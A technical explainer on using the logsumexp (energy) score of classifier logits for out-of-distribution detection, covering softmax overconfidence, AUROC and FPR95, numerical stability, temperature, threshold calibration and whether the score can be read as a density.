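# Energy scores from classifier logits for out-of-distribution detection, and the problem of feature collapse

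## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. The need for it is most obvious with classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them fits. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other. A detector gives each input a score, and the operator sets aside inputs whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

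One popular score for detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only the classifier itself and takes almost no extra computation. It is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the classifier's raw outputs (logsumexp), and its negative is called energy. The score fails when the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same internal representation as familiar ones, a fault researchers call feature collapse.

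### From input to probabilities

The body of a neural-network classifier, h, turns an input x (such as the pixel values of a photograph) into a vector of numbers h(x), called the features. The last layer is a linear map W with one row of weights per class. It multiplies each row by the features, entry by entry, and adds up the products to give one real number per class. These numbers, f_1(x) to f_K(x) for K classes, are the logits. Most networks also add a constant for each class, which the example below leaves out.

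Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p_k(x) = exp f_k(x) / (exp f_1(x) + … + exp f_K(x))

For example, a network with two features might classify images as cat, dog or truck, with rows of W equal to (1.5, 0) for cat, (0.5, 1) for dog and (−1, 1) for truck. An image with features (2, 1) then gets the logit 1.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 3 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 0.4, which add up to 27.8, so the probability of cat is 20.1 / 27.8, or 72%. The table shows what happens when the feature vector grows longer but keeps its direction.

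| Features | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3, 2, −1 | 72%, 27%, 1% |
| (4, 2) | 6, 4, −2 | 88%, 12%, 0.03% |
| (20, 10) | 30, 20, −10 | 99.995%, 0.005%, practically 0 |

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's softmax confidence. It depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 13, 12 and 9 give the same probabilities as 3, 2 and −1. Logsumexp keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

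### Why confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs

The softmax probabilities of the known classes add up to 100%, so there is no probability left for "none of these". The nearest substitute would be an even spread, a third each for cat, dog and truck, which requires three equal logits. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct label on cats, dogs and trucks but doesn't constrain the output for anything else, so it doesn't push the logits for an aeroplane to be equal. If an aeroplane happens to have a large first feature, the example network will confidently classify it as a cat. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this problem central to their case against using classifiers as detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that training doesn't lead a model to learn what distinguishes aeroplanes from animals if that knowledge doesn't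 help it separate cats from dogs.

The exponential makes this worse by turning a modest gap between logits into a large gap between probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger factor drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 100%. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, so a network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As the input is scaled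 up, it eventually stays in a single region, where each logit changes at its own steady rate. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others then grows without limit, as in the table, and the confidence rises with it. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in that region, a condition that a normally trained network is very unlikely to break.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to ordinary images. It does show that distance from the training data alone does not make a standard network unsure. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proves that adding a specially built extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data, because that class comes to dominate the original ones there.

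The problem is less severe with real images. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of those classes, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 76% on photographs of other kinds of objects. All three figures are high, but confidence is lower on the unfamiliar images, and a detector can rely on that difference alone.

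### In-distribution and out-of-distribution, near and far

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. This definition is broad, and researchers apply it differently. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, counts a dog that looks very different from the dogs in the training set as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the most widely used benchmark suite, counts a blurry dog as ID because "dog" is still the right answer, and reserves OOD for images of classes that the classifier lacks. Most published results follow the narrower usage, so a good result on new classes does not show that a method will work on images affected by fog or a new camera.

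Researchers also divide OOD data by how far it lies from the training data. According to *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the suite, near-OOD data differ from the ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD data also come from a visibly different domain. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the usual near-OOD set is CIFAR-100 and a usual far-OOD set is SVHN. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) describes CIFAR-10 as having 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, none shared with CIFAR-10, and SVHN consists of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. The CIFAR pair is hard because some classes are very similar. *OODformer* (2021) gives the example of "truck" in CIFAR-10 and "pickup truck" in CIFAR-100.

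ImageNet, the standard large collection with a thousand classes, is too varied for its OOD sets to be divided into near and far by meaning. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted them by how well existing detectors performed on them, and recent work such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keeps that grouping. Near OOD is therefore harder than far OOD on ImageNet by construction, and the gap is not evidence about the effect of semantic similarity.

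### Two numbers for the quality of a detector

Suppose five ID inputs have the scores 9.1, 8.4, 7.7, 6.2 and 4.0, and five OOD inputs have the scores 8.0, 5.1, 3.3, 2.6 and 1.8. A higher score indicates that an input is more like the training data.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random in-distribution (ID) input scores above a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Five ID and five OOD inputs form 25 pairs. The ID scores 9.1 and 8.4 exceed all five OOD scores, 7.7 and 6.2 each exceed all but the OOD score of 8.0, and 4.0 exceeds three. The ID score is therefore higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

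FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID inputs, so lower is better. With five ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, which puts the threshold at 4.0. The detector then also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, those scoring 8.0 and 5.1, so FPR95 is 40%.

FPR95 is much more sensitive than AUROC to the few ID inputs with the lowest scores. Raising the lowest ID score from 4.0 to 5.5 increases AUROC from 84% to 88% but halves FPR95 from 40% to 20%. The definition of FPR95 also varies. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the original ten scores, that gives 60% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

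AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can be badly overconfident and still detect OOD inputs fairly well. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had 91% confidence on noise, yet it reached an AUROC of 90% on that noise because its confidence on real digits was usually higher. Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in practice. If 100 inputs in 10,000 are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% catches 60 of them but also flags 495 ID inputs, so only about one in nine flagged inputs is OOD.

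Results vary considerably across real benchmarks. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained a Wide-ResNet, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. Averaged over 25 runs, the logsumexp score reached an AUROC of 94.6% against SVHN and 88.9% against CIFAR-100. Near OOD is not always harder to detect, however. The 2018 network of Hein and colleagues, with softmax confidence as the score, reached about 85% on both datasets. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues tested 14 models with four scores computed from the logits, including energy, and found an average FPR95 above 60%, which means that on average more than 60% of the OOD images passed as familiar at the usual threshold.

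### Two kinds of uncertainty

People often read a detection score as a measure of the model's uncertainty, which can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, such as a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and more training data would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier trained on 100 dogs and a single cat, which does poorly on cats because it needs more photographs of them.

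A single softmax output mixes uncertainty about ambiguous inputs with uncertainty about unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues found that its entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes, is reliably high for ambiguous in-distribution inputs. For the same out-of-distribution input, the entropy can be high in one network and low in another trained on the same data.

The usual baseline, the deep ensemble, uses that disagreement. It is a set of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Their averaged softmax output is the prediction, and uncertainty is measured by the entropy of that average or by how much the networks disagree. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues, the entropy of five averaged networks reached 97.7% against SVHN and 92.1% against CIFAR-100, about three points better than the logsumexp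 score of one network, but required five times the computation. More recently, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) also report in *probly* that a deep ensemble clearly outperforms a single network on far-OOD data for ImageNet.

Hofman and colleagues also explain why OOD detection has become the usual test of epistemic uncertainty. Inputs from a distribution the model wasn't trained on are the standard example of high epistemic uncertainty, so a sound measure should be higher for them than for familiar inputs. The test is also convenient, because ordinary datasets have no labels for true epistemic uncertainty, but a second dataset to supply the OOD inputs is easy to find.

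But the best possible OOD detection score and epistemic uncertainty are different quantities. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, which implies that the best possible score is the density of the OOD data at x divided by the density of the ID data at x. This ratio doesn't depend on labels or prediction errors, and it stays the same as more training data is collected, while epistemic uncertainty shrinks.

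Li and colleagues extend the same point to unlimited ID data, where a model would be certain of its parameters but OOD inputs would still exist. They fitted a linear last layer to fixed features for three classes, estimated its epistemic uncertainty, and found that detection got worse as the training set grew. This set-up favours their argument because a linear layer has few parameters, and ID data can determine all of them. ID data may not determine how a more flexible model behaves far from that data, so ensemble members can still disagree there.

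Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 networks, once by AUROC on OOD data and once by regret, the part of a model's expected error that a perfect predictor would avoid. They could estimate regret because about fifty people had labelled each test image. The rank correlation between the two rankings (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated) was 0.18 for near OOD and 0.04 for far OOD, although the regret ranking itself hardly changed when they retrained the networks (0.93). Agreement was better on a dataset of faces labelled with apparent age, at 0.64 and 0.47. The low correlations show that a method can be good at detecting OOD inputs, such as house numbers among photographs, but poor at identifying which ID images its network has yet to learn. They do not show that OOD inputs carry little epistemic uncertainty, because the researchers measured regret only on ID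 images.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that AUROC depends on both the quality of an uncertainty measure and the kind of shift in the test, so changing the OOD set can change which measure scores best.

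## Computing the score and setting a threshold

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the logsumexp score S(x) as a replacement for softmax confidence in classifiers that are already trained. Using it changes neither the network's weights nor its predictions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the input through the classifier and keep the logits f_1(x) to f_K(x), before the softmax.
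2. Compute S(x) = log(exp f_1(x) + … + exp f_K(x)), subtracting the largest logit first so that the exponentials stay within the computer's range.
3. Compute S for in-distribution inputs that played no part in training, and choose a threshold that most of them exceed, usually 95%.
4. Flag any new input whose score falls below the threshold.

Some software returns energy, −S(x), instead, so the rule there is to flag whatever lies above the threshold.

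### Keeping the exponentials in range

For the logits 3, 2 and −1 from the cat, dog and truck example, S is log 27.8, or 3.33. Adding the exponentials directly works for logits this small, but exponentials grow fast and can exceed the largest number a computer format can store. According to *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019), this happens for logits above about 11 in half precision, a common 16-bit format, and above about 88.7 in 32-bit single precision. Logits near 11 are not unusual. One CIFAR-10 photograph in the paper by Liu and colleagues has a score of 11.19, so its exponentials add up to about 72,000, which is more than the largest half-precision number, about 65,500.

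The remedy is to take the largest logit, m, out of the sum:

S(x) = m + log(exp(f_1(x) − m) + … + exp(f_K(x) − m))

For the example this gives 3 + log(1 + 0.37 + 0.02) = 3.33, as before. The largest term is always 1, so the sum cannot overflow, and any term that rounds to zero is too small to matter. When every logit is very negative, the direct formula rounds all the exponentials to zero and returns minus infinity, which the shifted formula also avoids. Blanchard and colleagues analysed the rounding errors and found the shifted formula about as accurate as the direct one. The logsumexp function in the Python library SciPy uses the shifted formula.

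Rounding is also a concern with 16-bit formats. bfloat16 has about the same range as single precision, but it rounds every number between 8 and 16 to the nearest sixteenth, so many inputs get identical scores. Computing both the logits and the score in single precision is safer.

### The distance from the largest logit

S can never be far from the largest logit. The sum of exponentials includes exp m, so S(x) is at least m. The sum has K terms and none exceeds exp m, so S(x) is at most m + log K:

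m ≤ S(x) ≤ m + log K

S is close to the lower limit when one class dominates, and it reaches the upper limit only when all the logits are equal. The width of this interval, log K, is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

With few classes, S and the largest logit are almost interchangeable as scores. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, the two scores' average AUROCs differ by about 0.1 points on both near and far OOD data. With a thousand classes, the many small terms in S can add up enough to affect detection, sometimes for the worse. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) reports an AUROC of 75.9% for the largest logit and 70.7% for S on ViT-B/16, a transformer network trained on ImageNet. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that the best score varied by network: softmax confidence for ResNet-50d, S for MobileNetV3 and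 the largest logit for Swin Transformer.

### What softmax confidence leaves out

Softmax confidence, p_max, is exp m divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Taking logarithms gives its exact relation to S:

log p_max(x) = m − S(x)

Softmax confidence therefore depends only on the gap between the largest logit and S. For example, the logits (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) differ by exactly 5 in every entry, so both give a confidence of 99.95%, but their scores are 10.0005 and 5.0005.

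Liu and colleagues show the same thing with real images. Their CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 on an SVHN house number, but the scores were 11.19 and 7.11. By the formula above, the largest logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1, so the largest logit alone would have separated these two images equally well.

The relation can be written as S(x) = m + log(1 / p_max(x)), so for a given largest logit m, S is higher when the network is less confident. Ambiguity between two classes with large logits therefore does not lower S. Suppose an ambiguous photograph of a cat or a dog has the logits (9, 8.8, 0), and an unfamiliar object has (5, 2, 0). Softmax confidence is 55% for the photograph and 95% for the object, which wrongly ranks the object as more familiar. S is 9.6 for the photograph and 5.1 for the object, which ranks them correctly.

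Liu and colleagues conclude that softmax confidence is a biased score, because m and S both tend to be high for familiar inputs, and subtracting one from the other discards useful information. They also connect S to the density of the inputs, but S can be used as a score without that interpretation. Whether the level of the logits separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs depends on the network and has to be tested empirically.

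### Results on pretrained networks

Liu and colleagues tested the score on WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without retraining them. They used six OOD sets: SVHN (house numbers), Textures (surface patterns), and four sets of scene photographs (Places365, iSUN, and the cropped and resized versions of LSUN). The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, were as follows.

| OOD set | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, S | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, S |
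|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, S accepted fewer OOD images from every set. Average AUROC rose by only about one point, and AUROC fell on SVHN and Textures.

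On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60% and average AUROC rose from 75.53% to 79.56%. About three quarters of the improvement in FPR95 came from the cropped LSUN images, where it fell from 66.54% to 35.32%. Across the other five sets, FPR95 fell by only about two points on average, and on SVHN it rose slightly, although AUROC improved.

The choice of OOD sets makes the method look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues excluded the resized LSUN images from their benchmark because visible artefacts make them too easy to detect. Without that set, the average improvement in FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is still 16.7 points. The pattern also holds for a different network, a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports an average FPR95 of 48.2% with softmax confidence and 32.6% with S, and AUROCs of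 91.2% and 91.8%, respectively.

How a network was trained can matter more than which of the two scores it uses. With S, the Wide-ResNets of Mukhoti and colleagues had an AUROC on SVHN 3.6 points higher than the one Liu and colleagues used. S also doesn't outperform softmax confidence on every architecture. On ImageNet, Gursoy and Mansard found that the AUROC of S was 2 points higher than that of softmax confidence on ResNet-50 but 9 points lower on ViT-B/16.

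### Why FPR95 improves while AUROC hardly moves

Unlike FPR95, which describes a single threshold, AUROC covers all thresholds and equals 100% minus the average share of OOD inputs accepted as the share of ID inputs accepted ranges evenly from 0% to 100%. Suppose a new score lowers the share of OOD inputs accepted by 18 percentage points at every threshold that accepts more than 90% of ID inputs, and makes no difference at stricter thresholds. FPR95 then improves by 18 points, but AUROC improves by only 1.8 points because the change affects only a tenth of the range being averaged.

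On SVHN and Textures, S accepts fewer OOD images than softmax confidence does at the 95% threshold but has a lower AUROC, so it must accept more of them at some other thresholds.

The gain at 95% is probably large because S ranks ambiguous images higher than softmax confidence does, which allows a stricter threshold. To accept 95% of ID images, a threshold has to be low enough to include hard ones, such as the image that could be a cat or a dog. If that image has a softmax confidence of 55%, a threshold low enough to accept it also accepts every unfamiliar object with a confidence of 60% or 90%. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 5.16% of its test images, so there were enough hard images to fill the bottom 5%. This explanation comes from the formula, and Liu and colleagues did not test it separately.

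*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detection in reinforcement learning, advises against choosing a detector by AUROC alone because a deployed detector runs at a single threshold. For someone who intends to accept 95% of familiar inputs, the FPR95 figures of Liu and colleagues are therefore more relevant than their AUROCs. Those figures are of little use to someone who needs to catch 95% of OOD inputs, because that requires a much stricter threshold, the one Zhang and colleagues use to define FPR95.

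### Temperature

The general form of the score has a temperature T, a positive number that divides the logits and multiplies the result:

S_T(x) = T log(exp(f_1(x)/T) + … + exp(f_K(x)/T))

Liu and colleagues raised the temperature T from 1 to 1,000 on their CIFAR-10 network and found that FPR95 increased. They recommend T = 1, so the temperature doesn't need tuning.

Large temperatures hurt detection because the score then depends on the logits almost only through their mean. When T is large, exp(f_k/T) is close to 1 + f_k/T, so S_T is close to T log K plus the mean logit, and T log K is the same for every input. Suppose one input has logits (12, −2, −4) and another has (3, 3, 3). At T = 1 their scores are 12.0 and 4.1, which fits the strong evidence for one class in the first input. Their mean logits are 2 and 3, so at T = 1,000 the second input scores higher. The mean is a poor measure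 of whether an input resembles the training data, because ordinary training raises the correct logit by exactly as much as it lowers the others in total.

By contrast, a large temperature improves detection with softmax confidence, although the benefit levels off, according to *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN. With temperature, the relation between the two scores becomes T log p_max = m − S_T. As T grows, softmax confidence therefore ranks inputs by the largest logit minus the mean logit, so it keeps the largest logit, which disappears from S_T. This probably helps explain why ODIN, which also makes a small change to each input, came close to S in the CIFAR-10 comparison of Liu and colleagues, with an average FPR95 of 35.71%.

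Temperatures below 1 are less risky, since S_T approaches the largest logit as T approaches zero. In *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022), temperatures between 0.5 and 1 worked best for detecting requests that a dialogue system was not built to handle.

The best temperature can depend on how the network was trained. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that a large temperature widened the gap between ID and OOD scores in a network whose training had included OOD images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) trains a network to produce a separate temperature for each input. Because T then varies between inputs, the factor of T in front of the logarithm affects their ranking, whereas a fixed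 factor would not. The paper reports that this factor reduced the separation between ID and OOD inputs, so its score omits it. For an ordinary classifier with no OOD data for tuning, T = 1 remains the sensible default.

### Choosing the threshold

With 1,000 held-out ID inputs and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the fiftieth-lowest score. The inputs should be held out from training because a network usually fits its training images more closely than new ones. Scores on training images therefore tend to be too high, and a threshold based on them would flag too many ID inputs.

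*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that in-distribution data is enough to control false alarms. Balancing false alarms against missed OOD inputs requires examples of OOD data. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate can miss very different shares of different OOD sets, such as 8% of cropped LSUN and 53% of Textures in the table above.

Two recent results describe how closely the actual false-alarm rate will match the target. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses a standard argument from conformal prediction, a family of methods for calibrating decisions on held-out data. With n calibration scores and a target rate α, the chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(n + 1), which is 5.1% for a 5% target and 1,000 scores. That guarantee averages over all the calibration sets that someone might have drawn, but an operator has only one. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*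 (2026) gives a bound for the threshold actually chosen. With probability 1 − δ, its false-alarm rate exceeds the target by no more than

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

For δ = 5%, the bound is 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 scores and 1.4 points with 10,000. It is conservative because it holds for every distribution of scores and every target rate. For a 5% target and 1,000 scores, the typical deviation is about 0.7 points. A thousand held-out inputs are therefore enough for most purposes, but a 0.1% target would need far more, since only one score in a thousand would lie at or below the threshold.

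Both guarantees assume that familiar inputs in use come from the same distribution as the held-out set. If a new camera lowers all the scores, false alarms will rise. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that recomputing the threshold from recent inputs cannot be a reliable remedy without labels. The proof compares a case where the scores of familiar inputs have drifted downwards and there are no OOD inputs with a case where familiar inputs have not changed but are now mixed with low-scoring OOD inputs. The overall distribution of scores can be identical in both, so any method that uses only unlabelled scores will set the same threshold. A threshold low enough to keep false alarms at the target in the first case will let some OOD inputs through in the second. Someone has to check a sample of recent inputs by hand to tell the two cases apart.

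### One threshold or one per class

An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can hide large differences between classes. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) compares a single threshold with a separate one for each predicted class. With separate thresholds, an image whose largest logit is "cat" has to pass the cat threshold. The table shows the paper's results for the logsumexp score. The middle columns give the lowest and highest share of ID images accepted in any class, and the last column gives the average share of OOD images missed.

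| Classifier | Classes | ID accepted, one threshold | ID accepted, one per class | OOD missed, one threshold → one per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 10 | 91.2–97.6% | 94.9–95.0% | 38% → 41% |
| Traffic signs, AlexNet | 43 | 75.0–100% | 93.3–95.0% | 32% → 34% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 83.8–100% | 93.9–95.0% | 73% → 71% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 1,000 | 69.7–100% | 90.0–94.9% | 58% → 66% |

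With a single threshold, the ImageNet detector rejected 30% of the familiar images in its worst class and none in its best. Because of these differences, the overall false-alarm rate rises if a class with many false alarms becomes more common after deployment, even if the images within each class look the same as before. Guarrera and colleagues simulated such changes in the mix of CIFAR-10 classes and found that the false-alarm rate moved further from 5% as the mix changed more. They add that an attacker could submit images from the worst classes to flood the system with false alarms.

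The results for separate thresholds look better than they would in practice. On CIFAR-10, every class came within 0.1 points of 95%, which is closer than chance would normally allow if Guarrera and colleagues had set the thresholds on different images. They therefore probably measured these figures on the calibration images, and new images would show more variation.

Separate thresholds also need enough data in each class, as Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge. Gursoy and Mansard calibrate on at most 5,000 ImageNet images, or about five per class, which is far too few to locate the lowest 5% of its scores. Separate thresholds make most sense when there are at most a few dozen classes, each class has several hundred held-out images, and the mix of classes is likely to change. With a thousand classes, the eight-point rise in missed OOD images on ImageNet is a substantial drawback.

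### Subtracting the average logits first

Another way to deal with differences between classes is to correct the logits before computing the score. Gursoy and Mansard argue that some classes generally have larger logits than others on ID data, whatever the image contains. They average each class's logit over the held-out ID images, subtract that average from the class's logit for every new input, and compute S from the results. This centring can help only if the averages differ between classes, because equal averages would shift every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

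They tested it on four ImageNet networks and five OOD sets, defining FPR95 as Zhang and colleagues do. The plain score had an average FPR95 of 63.23% and an AUROC of 81.82%. With centred logits the figures were 63.36% and 81.27%, both slightly worse. The largest change was on ResNet-50, where AUROC averaged over the five sets fell from 84.0% to 82.0%. AUROC rose only on the transformer Swin-T, from 78.1% to 78.3%.

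Gursoy and Mansard use centring as one part of TriScore, a detector that also measures how easily a small change to the features would alter the prediction, and how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. They do not recommend centring as a replacement for the plain score, and their results give no reason to centre the logits when S is the only score in use.

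## Whether the score can be read as a density or as epistemic uncertainty

The logsumexp score S(x) is useful as a detector whenever it ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, regardless of what its value means. Many papers also interpret the value. Some treat exp S(x) as an unnormalised probability density over inputs, so a low score would mean that x is rare in the training distribution. Others treat a low score as epistemic uncertainty. The standard training loss supports neither interpretation, and what S measures in an ordinary classifier depends largely on how gradient descent updates the last layer.

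### A joint density built from logits

The density reading comes from Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. An energy-based model turns a real-valued function into a probability density by taking the exponential of its negative and dividing by Z, the total over all possible inputs. Grathwohl and colleagues applied this to pairs of an input and a label, with the negative logit as the energy:

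p(x, k) = exp f_k(x) / Z

Adding up the K labels gives a density over inputs alone:

p(x) = (exp f_1(x) + … + exp f_K(x)) / Z = exp S(x) / Z

Hence log p(x) = S(x) − log Z. Nobody can compute Z for images, but it is the same for every input, so S and this density rank inputs in the same order. Dividing p(x, k) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the usual softmax probabilities, so the classifier's predictions do not change.

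These formulas define a density for any classifier whose Z is finite, but that density will resemble the one that produced the data only if training makes them similar.

### Training the density by sampling

Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained a network, which they call a joint energy-based model (JEM), to minimize the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p_k(x) for the correct class k, and to maximize the log density of the training images. The gradient of the log density has two terms. One raises S on training images, and the other lowers S on images sampled from the model's own density. If the model gives too much density to some kind of image, such images appear among the samples and training lowers their scores.

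Drawing the samples takes most of the compute. JEM starts from an image saved from an earlier round, or from pure noise 5% of the time, then changes the pixels in 20 small steps that increase S, adding a little random noise at each step. Each step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training update. Grathwohl and colleagues also report that training regularly diverged and that they had to restart it with a lower learning rate or stronger regularisation.

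Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-based Models and Their Practical Applications*, trace the divergence to poor samples. When the sampler produces images whose scores are not comparable to those of the training data, the two parts of the gradient become unbalanced. A density, unlike a softmax probability, has no upper limit, so nothing stops the imbalance from growing. They changed the objective so that these samples no longer destabilise training, and reached higher accuracy than the original JEM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The change also let them train on speech sounds, which had failed without it.

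The table gives AUROCs, in per cent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. CelebA contains photos of celebrities' faces. The last row comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared their ordinary classifier's score with JEM's.

| Network | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | S, trained as a log density | 67 | 67 | 75 |
| JEM | Softmax confidence | 89 | 87 | 79 |
| JEM | Flatness of the density around x | 83 | 82 | 79 |
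| Ordinary Wide-ResNet | Softmax confidence | 93 | 85 | 62 |
| Ordinary WideResNet | S | 91 | 87 | 78 |

In the one network trained to make S a log density, S was the worst of the three scores on every set. It did much better in an ordinary classifier without this training, by 24 points on SVHN. The two networks differ in other ways (Grathwohl and colleagues left out batch normalisation, a standard component), so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, it is hard to argue from these figures that S detects unfamiliar inputs because it approximates their density.

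A good density model need not be a good detector. Grathwohl and colleagues found that Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, had an AUROC of 5% on SVHN, so it gave a random house number a higher density than a random CIFAR-10 photograph 95% of the time. In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein (2021) tested energy-based models on tabular data and images and found that on most datasets they did not inherently outperform other density estimators at detection.

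One reason may be that the densest point in a space with thousands of dimensions can be very unlike a typical sample. If the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour image were independent draws from a bell curve, the densest image would be a uniform grey, but almost every draw would look like static and lie far from it. The third score in the table, the negative length of the gradient of log p(x), is meant to allow for this, on the theory that the density changes abruptly around an isolated peak.

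JEMs are still a specialised tool. d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026) note in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* that almost all work on them has used images. On 29 tabular datasets, they found that energy-based models classified competitively but generated less realistic records than other joint models. Nearly everyone who uses S as a detector computes it from an ordinary classifier, trained on only the cross-entropy half of the JEM objective.

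### What cross-entropy leaves undetermined

For an input with correct class k, the cross-entropy loss is S(x) − f_k(x). Adding the same number c to every logit raises both terms by c, so the loss doesn't change. The number can be different for each input. For any function c(x), the logits f_1(x) + c(x) to f_K(x) + c(x) give the same probabilities, predictions and loss as the original logits, but the score becomes S(x) + c(x). Sustek and colleagues conclude that standard training does not optimise p(x) at all.

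Adding c(x) = g(x) − S(x) to every logit turns S into any other function g. With c(x) = −S(x), every input scores exactly zero. With c(x) = −2S(x), the new score is −S(x), which ranks all inputs in reverse. The CIFAR-10 network of Liu and colleagues had an average AUROC of 91.9%, so this second network would have 8.1%, even though the two make identical predictions. JEM doesn't have this problem, because its second objective penalises any c(x) that is larger on samples than on training images.

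Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe energy scores as "provably aligned with the density of inputs". They argue that training raises S on in-distribution data because each training step raises the correct logit and lowers the others, and the correct logit dominates S.

The first half of the argument is right, and a short calculation shows how far the second half holds. If a small step of size η could move the logits freely, the correct logit would rise by η(1 − p_k) and every other logit f_j would fall by ηp_j. S responds to each logit in proportion to that class's probability, so it changes by about

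η × [p_k(1 − p_k) − the sum of p_j² over the wrong classes]

For the example with logits 3, 2 and −1 for cat, dog and truck, S rises by 0.13η if the label is cat. If the label is dog, S falls by 0.33η, because the step mainly lowers the large, incorrect cat logit. In general, S rises whenever the correct class has a probability above one half. Most training images reach that level, so training tends to raise S on them, as Liu and colleagues say.

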